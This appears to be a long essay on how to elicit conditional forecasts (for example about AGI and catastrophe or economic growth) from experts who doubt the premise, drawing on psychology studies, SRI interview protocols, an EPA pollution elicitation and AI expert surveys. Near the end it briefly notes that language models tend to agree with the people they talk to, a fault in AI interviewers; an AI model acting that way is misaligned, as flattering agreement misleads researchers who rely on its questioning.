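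Part of the trouble may be the word "will", which people also use for what they merely expect. In a second study, Shou and colleagues gave 138 people dilemmas in which the five "will survive" and gave 134 others the same dilemmas with a "100% chance" of survival. In all seven dilemmas with listed results, a larger share of people endorsed the sacrifice when given the number. For example, the share was 81% rather than 71% for an overloaded lifeboat, and 43% rather than 36% for the footbridge. People given the number may have doubted the outcome less, but they may also have been more inclined to calculate. The study didn't collect probability estimates, so the two effects are hard to separate.

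For an AI expert, this predicts an answer that looks like P(B|A) but carries a discount for the chance that A is false. The discount need not be irrational. Luria's villager was treating the white bears as testimony, and asking how far to trust the witness. Suppose the invented sceptic who gives AGI by 2030 a 2% chance, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 30% on learning that it had arrived, treats the question in the same way. She takes "AGI has arrived" as a report from a source that would say so in 95% of the cases where it was true and in 5% of the cases where it was false. By Bayes' rule,

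P(AGI | report) = (0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 28%

Suppose an expert sees a 30% risk of catastrophe with AGI and none without it. If she is asked to assume AGI but is only 28% sure that the premise is true, she will answer 8.4% (0.28 × 30%). She has treated the premise as a report that might be wrong, when the questioner wanted her estimate of the risk given AGI. To address this, the questioner can state that the condition is true with 100% certainty, then ask how sure she was of it while answering. If she says 28%, the questioner can divide 8.4% by 0.28 to recover her 30%, provided she sees no risk without AGI.

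Some premises contradict a belief so basic that people may restore it without noticing. Experimental philosophers met this problem when they asked whether people think free will is compatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. *One more time* (Giraud, Neves Leal and Cova, 2023) reviews the history. Eddy Nahmias and colleagues described a universe that is recreated again and again, with Jill stealing the same necklace each time, and 66% of participants said that she stole it of her own free will. This result may not show what participants thought determinism implies. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues later asked participants in such studies whether people in the deterministic universe could have decided differently even with everything beforehand exactly the same. Majorities of 57% and 71% agreed with statements of that sort, apparently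 assuming a freedom to choose that the premise excluded.

Giraud and colleagues thought that a more familiar story might work better, so they chose the time loop, which many people know from the film *Groundhog Day*. In one of their five studies, the story is about a physicist stranded in space who relives the same thirty years and cannot interfere with events on Earth. Before reading any explanation of determinism, 244 participants were asked how often a young man would solve a certain theorem over 100 further loops, and 81% said 100 times. After reading an explanation, 89% said that a murderer would kill his neighbour in all 100 loops, and most of those still held the murderer responsible.

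This seems to support the familiar explanation, although 78% of the people who had just answered "100" also scored above the midpoint on Nadelhoffer's measure. Giraud and colleagues attribute this to the measure's wording, since "He could have decided otherwise" may only mean that he would have done so if he had wanted something else, which determinism allows. Their last study, in which a colleague called Fred repeatedly steals a slice of cheesecake, tests this more clearly. Participants who said that Fred could have chosen not to steal it were then asked what they meant. About a fifth of them chose an option in which Fred might have refrained even if everything in the past had been the same. They made up about 17% of the people who had just said that Fred would steal the cheesecake in all 100 replays, and so may have accepted the premise in one answer and contradicted it in another.

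The same study also shows that people can consider a premise false of their own world and still reason from it without substituting another. Of the 202 participants, 106 thought that our universe does not work like the one in the story, and 92 of those 106 still gave the answers the story required. Of the 67 who thought the two universes were alike, 62 gave those answers, so the error rate was slightly higher among disbelievers.

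In a survey about AI, an expert could make a similar slip by answering that someone would switch the system off when the premise says that nobody can. A counting question like the one about the time loop could catch this kind of slip before the expert gives a forecast. The interviewer could ask, "In this scenario, out of 100 ordinary office tasks, how many can a person still do better than the system?" If the premise implies none and the expert answers thirty, the expert has pictured a weaker system, and the interviewer can return to the premise before asking about unemployment.

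Economists who run stated-preference surveys have dealt for decades with respondents who do not accept the premise. These surveys ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price, such as a cleaner river or a lower risk of disease, under a programme with a stated cost and effect. Some respondents refuse to take part in the valuation, for instance by offering nothing because they think the polluter should pay. Others answer as if the programme were different, without saying so. Cameron, DeShazo and Johnson (2011), in *Scenario Adjustment in Stated Preference Research*, used a survey about programmes to reduce health risks, in which respondents could assume that a programme would work differently for them than the questionnaire described. If a respondent offers $50 for a programme described as halving a risk, but expects it to cut the risk by only a quarter, the $50 is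 what they would pay for the smaller reduction.

Cameron and colleagues asked respondents follow-up questions about what they had assumed, and used the answers to correct the estimates. In 1993, a panel chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow had already advised the US government that such surveys should check whether respondents understood and accepted what they were told. The corresponding question for an AI expert is "What did you picture the system doing?", and the answers may explain some of the mild growth forecasts that economists give for rapid AI progress. Asking this and adjusting the estimates is better than discarding everyone who fails a check, as Giraud and colleagues did with about 11% of participants in each of their last two studies. If sceptics fail more often, excluding those who fail removes the people whose conditional judgments were hardest to get.

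### Defending a theory

Lay people who alter a trolley problem have little at stake, but experts often have a theory that the premise threatens, and sometimes a reputation built on that theory. Tetlock studied how specialists in world politics respond to close-call counterfactuals, which are claims that history nearly took another course. For example, the claim that the Cuban missile crisis almost ended in nuclear war is uncomfortable for anyone who believes that nuclear deterrence reliably keeps the peace.

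In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*, Tetlock (1998) found that experts tended to reject claims that events had almost turned out differently when those claims undermined their preferred explanation of the past. He called this the "I was not almost wrong" defence. In a second study, he found that experts embraced such claims when they protected the experts' own failed conditional forecasts, reasoning that the predicted event had nearly happened and so they had been almost right. Both tendencies were stronger in experts who scored high on a measure of the need for closure and simplicity, a preference for settled and tidy explanations.

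Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, extended the work to broad generalisations about history, such as the idea that states form alliances to balance any power that grows too strong. The more faith experts placed in such a law, the less plausible they found counterfactuals in which events could easily have escaped it. (Their probabilities for alternative histories also rose when Tetlock and Lebow had them imagine those histories in detail, a reason for caution about imagination exercises.)

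Rejecting such a counterfactual can be reasonable. If deterrence is robust, the missile crisis was less dangerous than it looked, and an expert with good evidence for the theory should say so. The evidence of defensiveness comes from comparing the two 1998 studies, in which experts found near misses less convincing when they counted against a theory than when they excused its failures. But the counterfactuals were about different events, so an expert could in principle be right to reject one and accept the other.

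These samples are the most relevant to the AI debate because the participants were professionals reasoning about their own subject. But Tetlock mostly asked them whether history could have gone another way, whereas experts in an AI survey judge what would follow from a stipulated condition. Someone defending a theory against a close-call claim can deny that the starting point could easily have been different, or that the difference would have mattered much. Stipulating the condition rules out only the first denial. An economist who has spent a career arguing that new technology always creates new jobs can fully accept the premise of AGI and still defend the theory by forecasting that employment will hardly change.

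An observer can't distinguish that forecast from a sincere application of a good theory, and in many cases it will be one. The mechanism also affects both sides of the AI debate. A researcher convinced that nobody can control a superintelligent system should have just as much trouble answering "if an AGI proves easy to control, how does the economy change?" A survey that puts threatening premises only to the sceptics will miss defensiveness in everyone else.

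An interviewer can word a question so that it threatens the expert's theory less. The interviewer might first ask what the theory predicts if machines can do every job at a lower cost than people, and only then ask whether the expert believes the prediction. An economist can then derive falling wages from her equations without conceding that the equations describe the future. Alternatively, the condition can acknowledge that the theory has been right so far: "New technology created new jobs in every decade up to 2030. Then the following happened." Both suggestions fit Tetlock's findings, but neither has been tested directly on AI experts.

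### Premises that seem wrong to entertain

Some people refuse to reason from a premise because they think a decent person would not. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied such refusals in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, which reports five experiments on lines of thought that people's moral communities forbid.

Two of the experiments concerned base rates, the background frequencies that should inform any estimate of risk. Participants considered how much an insurer should charge for fire coverage in districts with different fire rates. Most people accept charging more where fires are more common. But when participants learned that the high-risk districts were also largely Black, those with strong egalitarian views were the least willing to use the fire rates and the angriest at anyone who did. Egalitarians who had used those rates before learning about the racial pattern then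 tried to reaffirm their fair-mindedness.

In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues presented Christian fundamentalists and others with "heretical counterfactuals," which apply everyday cause and effect to the Bible. One was that if Joseph had left Mary, Jesus would have grown up in a one-parent household and developed a different personality. The fundamentalists were the most likely to reject such claims, and just contemplating them prompted what the researchers call moral cleansing, an effort to reaffirm one's commitment to the values at stake.

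Some of these refusals reflect moral objections rather than poor reasoning. A person may understand the fire statistics and still think it unjust to set prices by them. In the second study by Shou and colleagues, 57% of participants did not endorse pushing someone off the footbridge in a trolley problem, even with a stated 100% chance of saving five lives. Remaining doubt about that chance may explain some of these responses, but Shou and colleagues also point to protected values, which people will not trade for other goods whatever the odds.

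Among AI experts, critics such as Bender, who object to anyone asking about AI doom, are the obvious candidates for this kind of resistance. If their objection works like the ones in Tetlock's experiments, they should be angry at the questioner as well as sceptical of the question. They might also follow any answer with a statement about the people AI already harms. But that statement would be poor evidence of moral cleansing, because they would say the same thing if they had weighed present harms against possible future ones and decided that the present ones matter more.

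Asking for a purpose that the expert shares could help. Someone who won't estimate the risk of catastrophe for use in a company's publicity may do so for a regulator deciding how to divide a budget between present and future harms. If the expert still refuses, recording the refusal and the reasons for it is more sensible than pressing for a number. Pressing would probably produce a protest answer, such as zero, which an analyst might mistake for an estimate.

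### Disliking the remedy

People can resist a morally harmless premise because they dislike what would be done about it. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) gave Republicans and Democrats in the United States a scientific statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit during the century, and varied the policy presented with it. Among Republicans, 22% agreed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was government regulation, such as a tax on emissions, compared with 55% when the policy relied on the free market. The policy made no difference to the Democrats' agreement.

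Left-leaning participants showed the same tendency on another subject. Campbell and Kay told people about violent home break-ins and proposed either looser or tighter gun laws as the remedy. Supporters of gun control played down the frequency of break-ins when the remedy was looser laws. The remedy gave no information about the size of the problem in either experiment, so a person who was only weighing evidence would have given the same answer in both versions.

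Proposed measures to prevent AI catastrophe include licensing, bans and pauses in development. An expert who thinks these measures would do serious damage, or would hand control of the technology to a few governments and companies, has a motive to keep their estimate of the probability of catastrophe low, while someone who has long wanted strict regulation has a motive to raise it. These motives can affect P(A), P(B|A) or both. A sceptic who grants AGI for the sake of argument has, if anything, more reason to resist the claim that it would lead to catastrophe, because that claim is used to justify the measures.

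Campbell and Kay's participants were members of the public, answering about subjects on which American parties had long-established positions. Experts know more about the evidence, which might make them less susceptible, but they also know more about the policies and may feel more strongly about them. Researchers could easily adapt Campbell and Kay's design to experts by telling half of a group that high estimates will be used to argue for a halt in development, and the other half that they will be used to argue for compulsory insurance. If the two halves gave different values of P(B|A) for the same condition, the difference would measure how much the proposed remedy affected the answers.

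Similar comparisons could test for other kinds of resistance. A sceptic who gives a mild forecast because the evidence supports it should give roughly the same forecast whether the condition is introduced with "suppose" or presented as a report from an invented country, and whether the wording is that AGI "will" arrive or that it is 100% certain to. If the forecast jumps when only the presentation changes, the earlier answer was not a settled view of the consequences. Such experiments need large groups, though, and Karger's project had 11 sceptics. With so few people, the only practical option is to ask each person both versions, but they will remember their first answer and may want to stand by it.

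## Structured interviews with experts who doubt the condition

An interviewer who has several hours with one expert can ask what the expert is picturing, so they don't need a large sample to find out. The expert can also argue against the condition first, then say what would follow if that argument turned out to be wrong. Decision analysts developed a procedure for such interviews in the 1970s, and researchers still use versions of it.

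### The five stages of an SRI interview

The procedure comes from the Decision Analysis Group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) describes how the group turned people's judgments about uncertain quantities into probabilities. *Probability Encoding Manual* (Matheson and Stael von Holstein, 1978) sets out the method for the US defence research agency. The interview has five stages: motivating, structuring, conditioning, encoding and verifying. SRI's analysts wanted to reduce bias in general, but each stage also helps with an expert who doubts the condition.

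In the motivating stage, the interviewer explains what the numbers are for and looks for reasons the expert might skew them. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt point out in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (2015) that some biases come from wanting a particular result rather than from faulty reasoning. A sceptic may fear that a headline will report a high conditional estimate without the condition. The interviewer can promise to publish P(A) next to P(B|A), or to keep the expert's name confidential, and can explain that answering a conditional question concedes nothing about the condition.

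Structuring means defining the quantity so precisely that nobody can misread it. The standard check is the clairvoyant test, which a question passes if someone who knows everything, including the future, could answer it without asking what it means. "If AGI arrives by 2030, will many people lose their jobs?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask which definition of AGI, which country and how many people. A better condition might be that by the end of 2032, a named panel of employers rates a commercially available AI system as at least equal to their own staff on 95 of 100 listed office tasks. An expert who objects that the condition is vague can help rewrite it at this stage.

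The interviewer should apply the clairvoyant test to the condition and the outcome separately. If the condition never comes true, a clairvoyant who knows only what actually happens cannot say what would have followed, even if the question is worded clearly.

The next stage is called conditioning, though it has nothing to do with conditional probability. The interviewer asks the expert to lay out the relevant evidence before giving any numbers, so that the estimate doesn't depend on whatever comes to mind first. With a doubter, it helps to separate evidence about P(A) from evidence about P(B|A). AI systems' mistakes on long projects may count against A. Firms took decades to reorganise around electricity, which counts against rapid job losses even if A is true, so this evidence bears on P(B|A).

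In the encoding stage, the expert gives numbers. SRI's interviewers could use a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector of adjustable size. The expert chooses between betting on the event and betting that a spinner will land on the colour, and the interviewer resizes the sector until the expert has no preference. The sector's share of the disc is then the expert's probability.

Interviewers have to modify the probability-wheel bet when an expert doubts the condition. Suppose the expert can bet either on the wheel or on AGI arriving (A) and unemployment doubling (B), with a $100 prize for winning either bet. An expert who gives AGI a 2% chance will prefer the wheel unless its winning sector is tiny, so the interviewer will end up measuring P(A and B). To measure P(B|A), the interviewer has to follow de Finetti and call off both bets if AGI doesn't arrive.

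Finally, the interviewer verifies the numbers by reading them back, working out what they imply and asking whether the expert really believes them. For a conditional forecast, this includes multiplying P(A) by P(B|A) and showing the expert the result.

PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, describes a protocol that largely follows SRI's but begins with selecting experts to represent all points of view. This matters for AI because inviting only experts who find the condition plausible avoids premise rejection but leaves out sceptics' judgments.

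### Approaching the condition in steps

SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, is one of five protocols that Soares, Colson and colleagues compare in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, a report on healthcare decisions. In SHELF, experts first make private judgments, then discuss them and agree on a distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion. A sceptic can accept this distribution without believing it, but that also means it doesn't reveal what the sceptic thinks.

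SHELF's method for dependent quantities is more useful here. Suppose economic growth depends on how much office work AI can do. The facilitator first elicits a distribution for the share of office work AI can do, then fixes that share at several values and elicits growth at each one. *Review of SEE guidelines*, a survey of guidance on structured expert elicitation, also lists conditional probabilities among the ways to handle dependence.

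An economist who expects AI to do 20% of office work by 2035 can forecast economic growth for that familiar case first, then for 50% and 95%. Suppose her median forecasts are 2.2%, 3.0% and 3.1% a year. The facilitator can then ask why the last increase is so small. The economist may think that energy supply, construction and regulation would limit growth whatever happened in offices, which is a view about the consequences of automation. Or she may still have been picturing the 50% case when she made the last forecast. If the facilitator had asked only about the 95% case, she might have given the same 3.1%, and the facilitator would have had no sign that it needed explaining.

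### Fine particles and a doubtful cause

In 2006, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used this kind of interview to study deaths from fine airborne particles, those less than 2.5 micrometres across. Places with more of these particles had higher death rates, but experts differed in how sure they were that the particles caused the deaths. The answer mattered to regulators because, according to Industrial Economics' *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006), avoided deaths made up 85% to 95% of the monetary benefits in the EPA's analyses of several major air-pollution rules. Henry Roman and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2008 as *Expert Judgment Assessment of The Mortality Impact*.

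The experts had to assume that the link between particles and deaths was causal, then estimate the percentage by which annual deaths among US adults would fall if average particle levels fell permanently by one microgram per cubic metre. This condition concerned a fact about the present rather than a future event, but it put doubters in the same position, because they had to estimate the size of an effect they weren't convinced existed.

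Industrial Economics, a consulting firm, recruited 12 experts, mostly through peer nominations. Eight were epidemiologists, three were toxicologists and one was a medical researcher. Each received more than 150 papers and then had an interview of about eight hours with a specialist in elicitation and an expert on particle exposure. The interviewers asked for evidence on both sides of each issue before asking for numbers. Software drew each expert's distribution during the interview and converted it into deaths per year, so that the expert could see what it implied.

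The experts put the probability of a causal link at anywhere from 35% to 100%, and ten of the 12 put it at 90% or more. They could build this probability into their estimate of the effect or keep the two apart. Five built it in, and the other seven kept it separate. These are the separate judgments for places with higher pollution:

| Expert | Probability that the link is causal | Median fall in deaths if it is |
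|---|---|---|
| E | 99% | 2.0% |
| L | 99% | 1.0% |
| B | 98% | 1.2% |
| D | 95% | 0.9% |
| I | 95% | 1.3% |
| G | 70% | 1.0% |
| K | 35% | 0.7% |

Expert G seriously doubted the condition, yet gave the same conditional median as Expert L, who was almost certain of it. G's doubt evidently did not affect his estimate of the effect, or at least not enough to make it differ from the estimates of experts who accepted the condition.

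Expert K's answers are harder to interpret because he gave the lowest figure in both columns. At lower pollution levels, his conditional median was 0.4%. His doubt about causation may have lowered his conditional estimate, but the interview also recorded an independent reason for a low figure. Several colleagues adjusted the results of one large study upwards because its participants were unusually well educated or because its monitors measured their exposure poorly. K made neither adjustment, which would lower his estimate even if he were certain that particles cause deaths.

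If K had built his doubt into his distribution, these details would have been much harder to see. He expected a 0.7% fall in deaths if the link was causal, and he gave a 35% chance that it was. His combined distribution would have put a 65% chance on exactly zero effect, so its median would have been zero, and a reader could easily have concluded that he thought cleaner air saves nobody. Its mean would have been a fall of about 0.25%. In an earlier pilot study, all five experts had included the probability of causality in their estimates, and their medians ranged from zero to 0.7%. Those medians alone don't show whether the low ones came from doubt about causality or from belief in a small effect.

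Separating the two judgments did not remove every difficulty. When the experts met after the interviews, they discussed causality more than any other subject. One said it was hard to put doubt about causation entirely out of mind while estimating the effect, so multiplying the two judgments might count the doubt twice. Expert A had originally presented his distribution as conditional on a causal link, but after the meeting he reclassified it as already including his doubt.

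So even after a day of careful questioning, an expert could be unsure whether his numbers were conditional. The ambiguity made little difference for A, who thought a causal link 95% likely, because his average effect differed by only 5% between the two interpretations. For a sceptic who gives AGI a 2% chance and sees no risk of catastrophe without it, switching interpretations would change the estimated probability of catastrophe by a factor of 50.

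The condition also caused trouble with the clairvoyant test. Some experts asked "causal at what concentration?", and Expert L eventually gave 99% at higher levels but 75% at lower ones. Expert E raised his probability from 95% to 99% after a colleague pointed out that the remaining 5% was his probability of no effect, however small. The project team reviewed the wording and judged it clear enough.

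Six outside reviewers praised the study, but some doubted that the experts had fully understood the choice between separate and combined judgments. Mansfield and Patil (2006), in *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation*, report that one reviewer, Douglas Crawford-Brown, suggested having some experts answer in both forms and comparing the results. This would also suit AI interviews. If a sceptic's combined estimate is no lower than her conditional one, she probably never separated them. Another reviewer, John Evans, preferred combined judgments because he doubted that there was enough evidence to judge some of the parts separately.

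### Interviews with AI researchers

No comparable standard exists for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and finds no consensus on the state of the art. It lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as one of the obstacles. It also notes that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail, which is much harder with general-purpose AI. Interviewers will therefore find it harder to write questions that pass the clairvoyant test.

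The largest early set of interviews was less formal. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates spoke to 97 AI researchers about the future of AI, and the *“AI Risk Discussions” website* later announced the release of 83 transcripts and a quantitative analysis. Gates chose 92 of the researchers from people who had submitted papers to two major machine-learning conferences and found the other five through recommendations.

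Gates began by asking the researchers open questions about the benefits and risks of AI. Gates then described systems capable enough to replace every human job, pointed to a decade of rapid progress, and asked whether and when such systems would exist. Next, Gates asked the researchers to imagine an AI chief executive instructed to maximise profit without exploiting people, and to say what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous.

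At some point in the conversation, 73 researchers said that such AI would arrive, while 21 said only that it never would. Of the 97 researchers, 95 responded to the argument about danger, so doubt about the condition seldom ended the discussion. But when people rejected AGI or the arguments, Gates tended to skip a later question about whether they might work on the problem themselves, to spare them frustration.

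Researchers who accepted the argument were also likely to expect AGI. That correlation has at least two explanations. Some who rejected the argument said that developers would test systems and fix problems before release, which is a view about what would happen if the condition held. Others may have rejected it because they didn't believe such systems would exist. Gates asked researchers to react to an argument, not to estimate P(A) and P(B|A), so the data can't separate the two groups. The analysts' categories are also rough, because one person did most of the sorting and nobody checked all of it. The interviews predate ChatGPT's release, so the researchers' forecasts of when AGI would arrive are now mainly of historical interest.

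*Big Picture AI Safety* reports on 17 semi-structured interviews with AI safety experts. Most people in that field already take the condition seriously, so interviewing them does little to help explain what sceptics think.

More recently, in *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared the results for 30 speakers with the work of two human coders. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76% depended on at least one premise that the speaker had not stated. Speakers left 5% of their forecasts implicit, compared with about a third of their causal claims and 40% of their definitions. A listener is therefore more likely to hear that AGI is a long way off than what the speaker means by "AGI" or how it would cause harm.

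The models filled the gaps as if each speaker's argument were coherent. This can hide silent substitution, because a model can supply whatever premise makes a mild forecast reasonable. Koçak and colleagues note that an analyst working from a transcript cannot ask follow-up questions about hidden assumptions, unlike someone conducting a live discussion.

An AI system could also conduct the interviews, putting the same follow-up questions to hundreds of experts at little cost. But language models tend to agree with the people they talk to, which is a serious fault in an interviewer who has to notice when an answer no longer assumes the condition. Randomly assigning experts to human and AI interviewers would test the method better than checking whether the transcripts are fluent and the participants satisfied. Researchers could then compare how many experts in each group refused to answer, how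 many pictured the wrong condition, and how much their estimates changed in a second interview.

### An illustrative interview

The economist and numbers in this illustrative conversation are invented. The condition is the one about 95 of 100 office tasks by the end of 2032. The outcome is that US unemployment stays above 12% for a full year before 2040.

"That system won't exist," the economist says. "They lose track of any project that takes months." The interviewer writes this down and reads it back: "You expect them to be unreliable on long projects, even in 2032. How likely is it that you're wrong and the system is on sale by then?" The economist settles on 4%.

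The interviewer then asks what would have had to happen for the system to exist. "Someone would have found a way for it to learn on the job, like a new employee," the economist replies. "Firms would adopt it faster too, because they wouldn't have to redesign everything around it." The interviewer asks how likely 12% unemployment is in that case, and the economist says 2%.

"So if we took 100 futures in which firms can buy this system, unemployment would pass 12% in two of them?"

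"No, I meant two in 100 overall. If firms can really buy it, more like 35."

The interviewer reads back the economist's estimates of a 4% chance of the system and a 35% chance of high unemployment if it comes. That makes the chance of both 1.4%, and the economist agrees. "When you said 35%, how many of the 100 tasks could staff still do better?" the interviewer asks. "Maybe thirty, the awkward ones." The interviewer points out that the condition allows five at most. The economist raises the 35% to 45%, and the interviewer records both figures and the reason for the change.

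The economist might instead have defended the 2% by saying that firms would cut hours before jobs. That would have been a real view about the consequences, and the interviewer should have accepted it once the economist had passed the check on the 100 tasks.

### What interviews cost

Both follow-up questions in the illustration raised the estimate. Asking them only after low estimates would bias the results upwards, so the interviewer should ask every expert the same questions. This includes an expert who says 90%, who may be picturing a system far more powerful than the one in the condition.

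Interviewers can also change what experts believe. In a follow-up five or six months later, 51% of Gates's participants said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. The discussion may have improved their judgment, but in Gates's script, reasons to expect advanced AI came before the question of whether it would arrive. An interviewer who wants a sceptic's own P(A) should ask for it before making any case for A.

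Long interviews take a lot of preparation. Industrial Economics and its partners spent 16 months developing their questions. Eight of the experts they invited declined, most often because of scheduling, and someone who thinks the premise is silly has even less reason to give up a day to discuss it. Warner North, one of the particle study's peer reviewers, wanted the panel to include a well-known sceptic.

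The resulting samples are small, though that matters less when experts broadly agree. Removing any one of the 12 particle experts changed the average estimate of avoided deaths by no more than 8%, partly because the experts all relied on many of the same studies. AI experts disagree much more, as Karger's project showed, so an average of a dozen of them would depend heavily on who agreed to take part. Even the 24 interviews used for the AI conditional trees are few for estimating what the whole field thinks.

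After several hours, an expert may also offer a number just to satisfy the interviewer. Industrial Economics reduced this pressure by asking for a range as well as a best estimate of the probability that the link was causal. Expert K, for example, gave a best estimate of 35% and a range of 5% to 50%. One participant still thought such figures were too precise and wanted verbal categories instead. An AI expert who can say only "somewhere between 5% and 60%" should not be pressed for anything more precise. If the expert would have to invent even a range, the interviewer can leave the number blank.

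## Surveys that stipulate a scenario

An interviewer can correct an expert who has pictured the wrong AI system, but a survey writer has only the wording of the condition to prevent that mistake. However, the survey writer can give sceptics and enthusiasts the same condition and compare their answers directly.

In the most thorough survey of this kind so far, Karger and colleagues asked economists and others to forecast the US economy under three levels of AI progress. The median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year around 2050 even if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. That forecast is modest for such a dramatic scenario, and the survey offers unusually good evidence about how to interpret it.

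### Three futures for 2030

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Each scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student, handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, AI is an effective collaborator. It handles almost all freelance software jobs that would take a person five days, robots do the dishes as quickly as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
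- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days and outdoes every freelance software engineer, customer service agent, paralegal and clerical worker. Robots can help in any home or factory.

Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios were about capability, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of integrating AI could delay its use. An ability counted only if AI could do the job as cheaply and reliably as people do today. This makes the premise easier for a sceptical economist to accept, because she can grant that AI has these abilities and still argue that firms will be slow to use them. But it also means that every growth forecast includes an unstated forecast about adoption.

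For each economic measure, the researchers first collected an unconditional forecast and then a forecast for each scenario. They also asked how likely each scenario was. Putting the unconditional question first lets an expert record her disbelief, which may make her more willing to reason from a premise she doubts. But she may also keep her later forecasts too close to her first one.

The researchers then checked that each person's scenario probabilities added up to 100% and that the conditional forecasts were compatible with the unconditional one. The economists' figures for growth up to 2030 illustrate the second check. Weighting their median forecast for each scenario by its average probability gives

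0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% = 2.5%

which equals their median unconditional forecast. (Strictly, the rule applies to one person's averages, not to a group's medians.) Karger and colleagues contacted people whose answers failed a check and invited them to revise. If someone didn't, the researchers removed the forecasts for some checks and kept them for others. The whole process changed the group results only slightly.

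Such checks can detect arithmetic errors and people who forget the probabilities they gave earlier, but not someone who consistently pictured a weaker AI than the scenario stipulates, because that person's answers would still fit together.

The survey took eight hours on average. Economists and AI experts received $100 an hour for five to ten hours, and superforecasters received $60 an hour. Members of the public received $30, later raised to $40, for completing it. Prizes of up to $500 for the best written explanations gave people a reason to think about the scenarios and not just fill in numbers.

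Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 finished the survey. Removing those who didn't meet the criteria left 69 economists and 52 AI experts (27 in industry and 25 in policy). The researchers also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Only two of the economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. The economists who took part were more junior and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted their answers by experience and continent. This weighting can't correct for sceptics who declined because they found the scenarios silly.

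### Similar odds, different consequences

The table gives each group's average probability for the rapid scenario and its median forecasts of annual growth in 2045–2049. The last column shows the range from the median 10th percentile forecast to the median 90th percentile forecast.

| Group | Chance of rapid scenario | Growth, unconditional | Growth if rapid | Range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
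| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 18.1% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Economists and AI experts nearly agree on how likely the rapid scenario is, but their growth forecasts for it differ by almost two percentage points a year. Economists did expect the scenario to matter, with a median forecast for labour force participation in 2050 of 55% under rapid progress, compared with 58.3% unconditionally. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth under rapid progress. Karger and colleagues point out that the United States has seen comparable figures before. No group's median growth forecast was close to the 30% a year that some economists have discussed.

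The survey asked for medians, so the unconditional forecasts alone could not have revealed these views. Suppose an economist gives the rapid scenario a 14% chance and expects it to bring growth of 30% a year. That would raise her average forecast by about four percentage points but hardly move her median, because she still gives ordinary growth an 86% chance. An unconditional median of 2.5% is therefore compatible with almost any opinion about what very capable AI would do.

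Some economists have since made stronger claims. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on a statement warning that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did. The signatories aren't a random sample of economists, and saying that AI "could" do this is compatible with a median of 3.5% and a 10% chance of growth above 7%.

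### Splitting up the disagreement

Experts may disagree about the economy mainly because they expect different AI. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects published estimates, including an extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Karger and colleagues quote his conclusion that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* likewise begins its list of disputed questions with which jobs AI can automate. It contrasts Acemoglu's small productivity gains with Anton Korinek's scenarios, in which growth reaches 18% a year.

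If Cunningham is right, a sceptic's mild forecast is mostly a forecast of weak AI, and experts should converge once a survey stipulates strong AI. Karger and colleagues tested this by taking the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread, and dividing it by source. The calculation has four steps:

1. Fit a bell curve to the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles that each economist gave for growth unconditionally, and another to those for the rapid scenario.
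2. Use her probability for the rapid scenario to work out what she must believe about growth in the other two scenarios combined.
3. Pool everyone's beliefs. In effect, this means drawing a scenario at random according to its average probability, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's curve for the scenario. Economists who find a scenario more likely count for more within it.
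4. Divide the variance of the pooled results into four parts: each person's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario, disagreement between people about growth within a scenario, each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and disagreement about how likely the scenarios are.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% with it and 2% without it. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. Here are the results for this pair and for the real economists:

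| Source of variance | Invented pair | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

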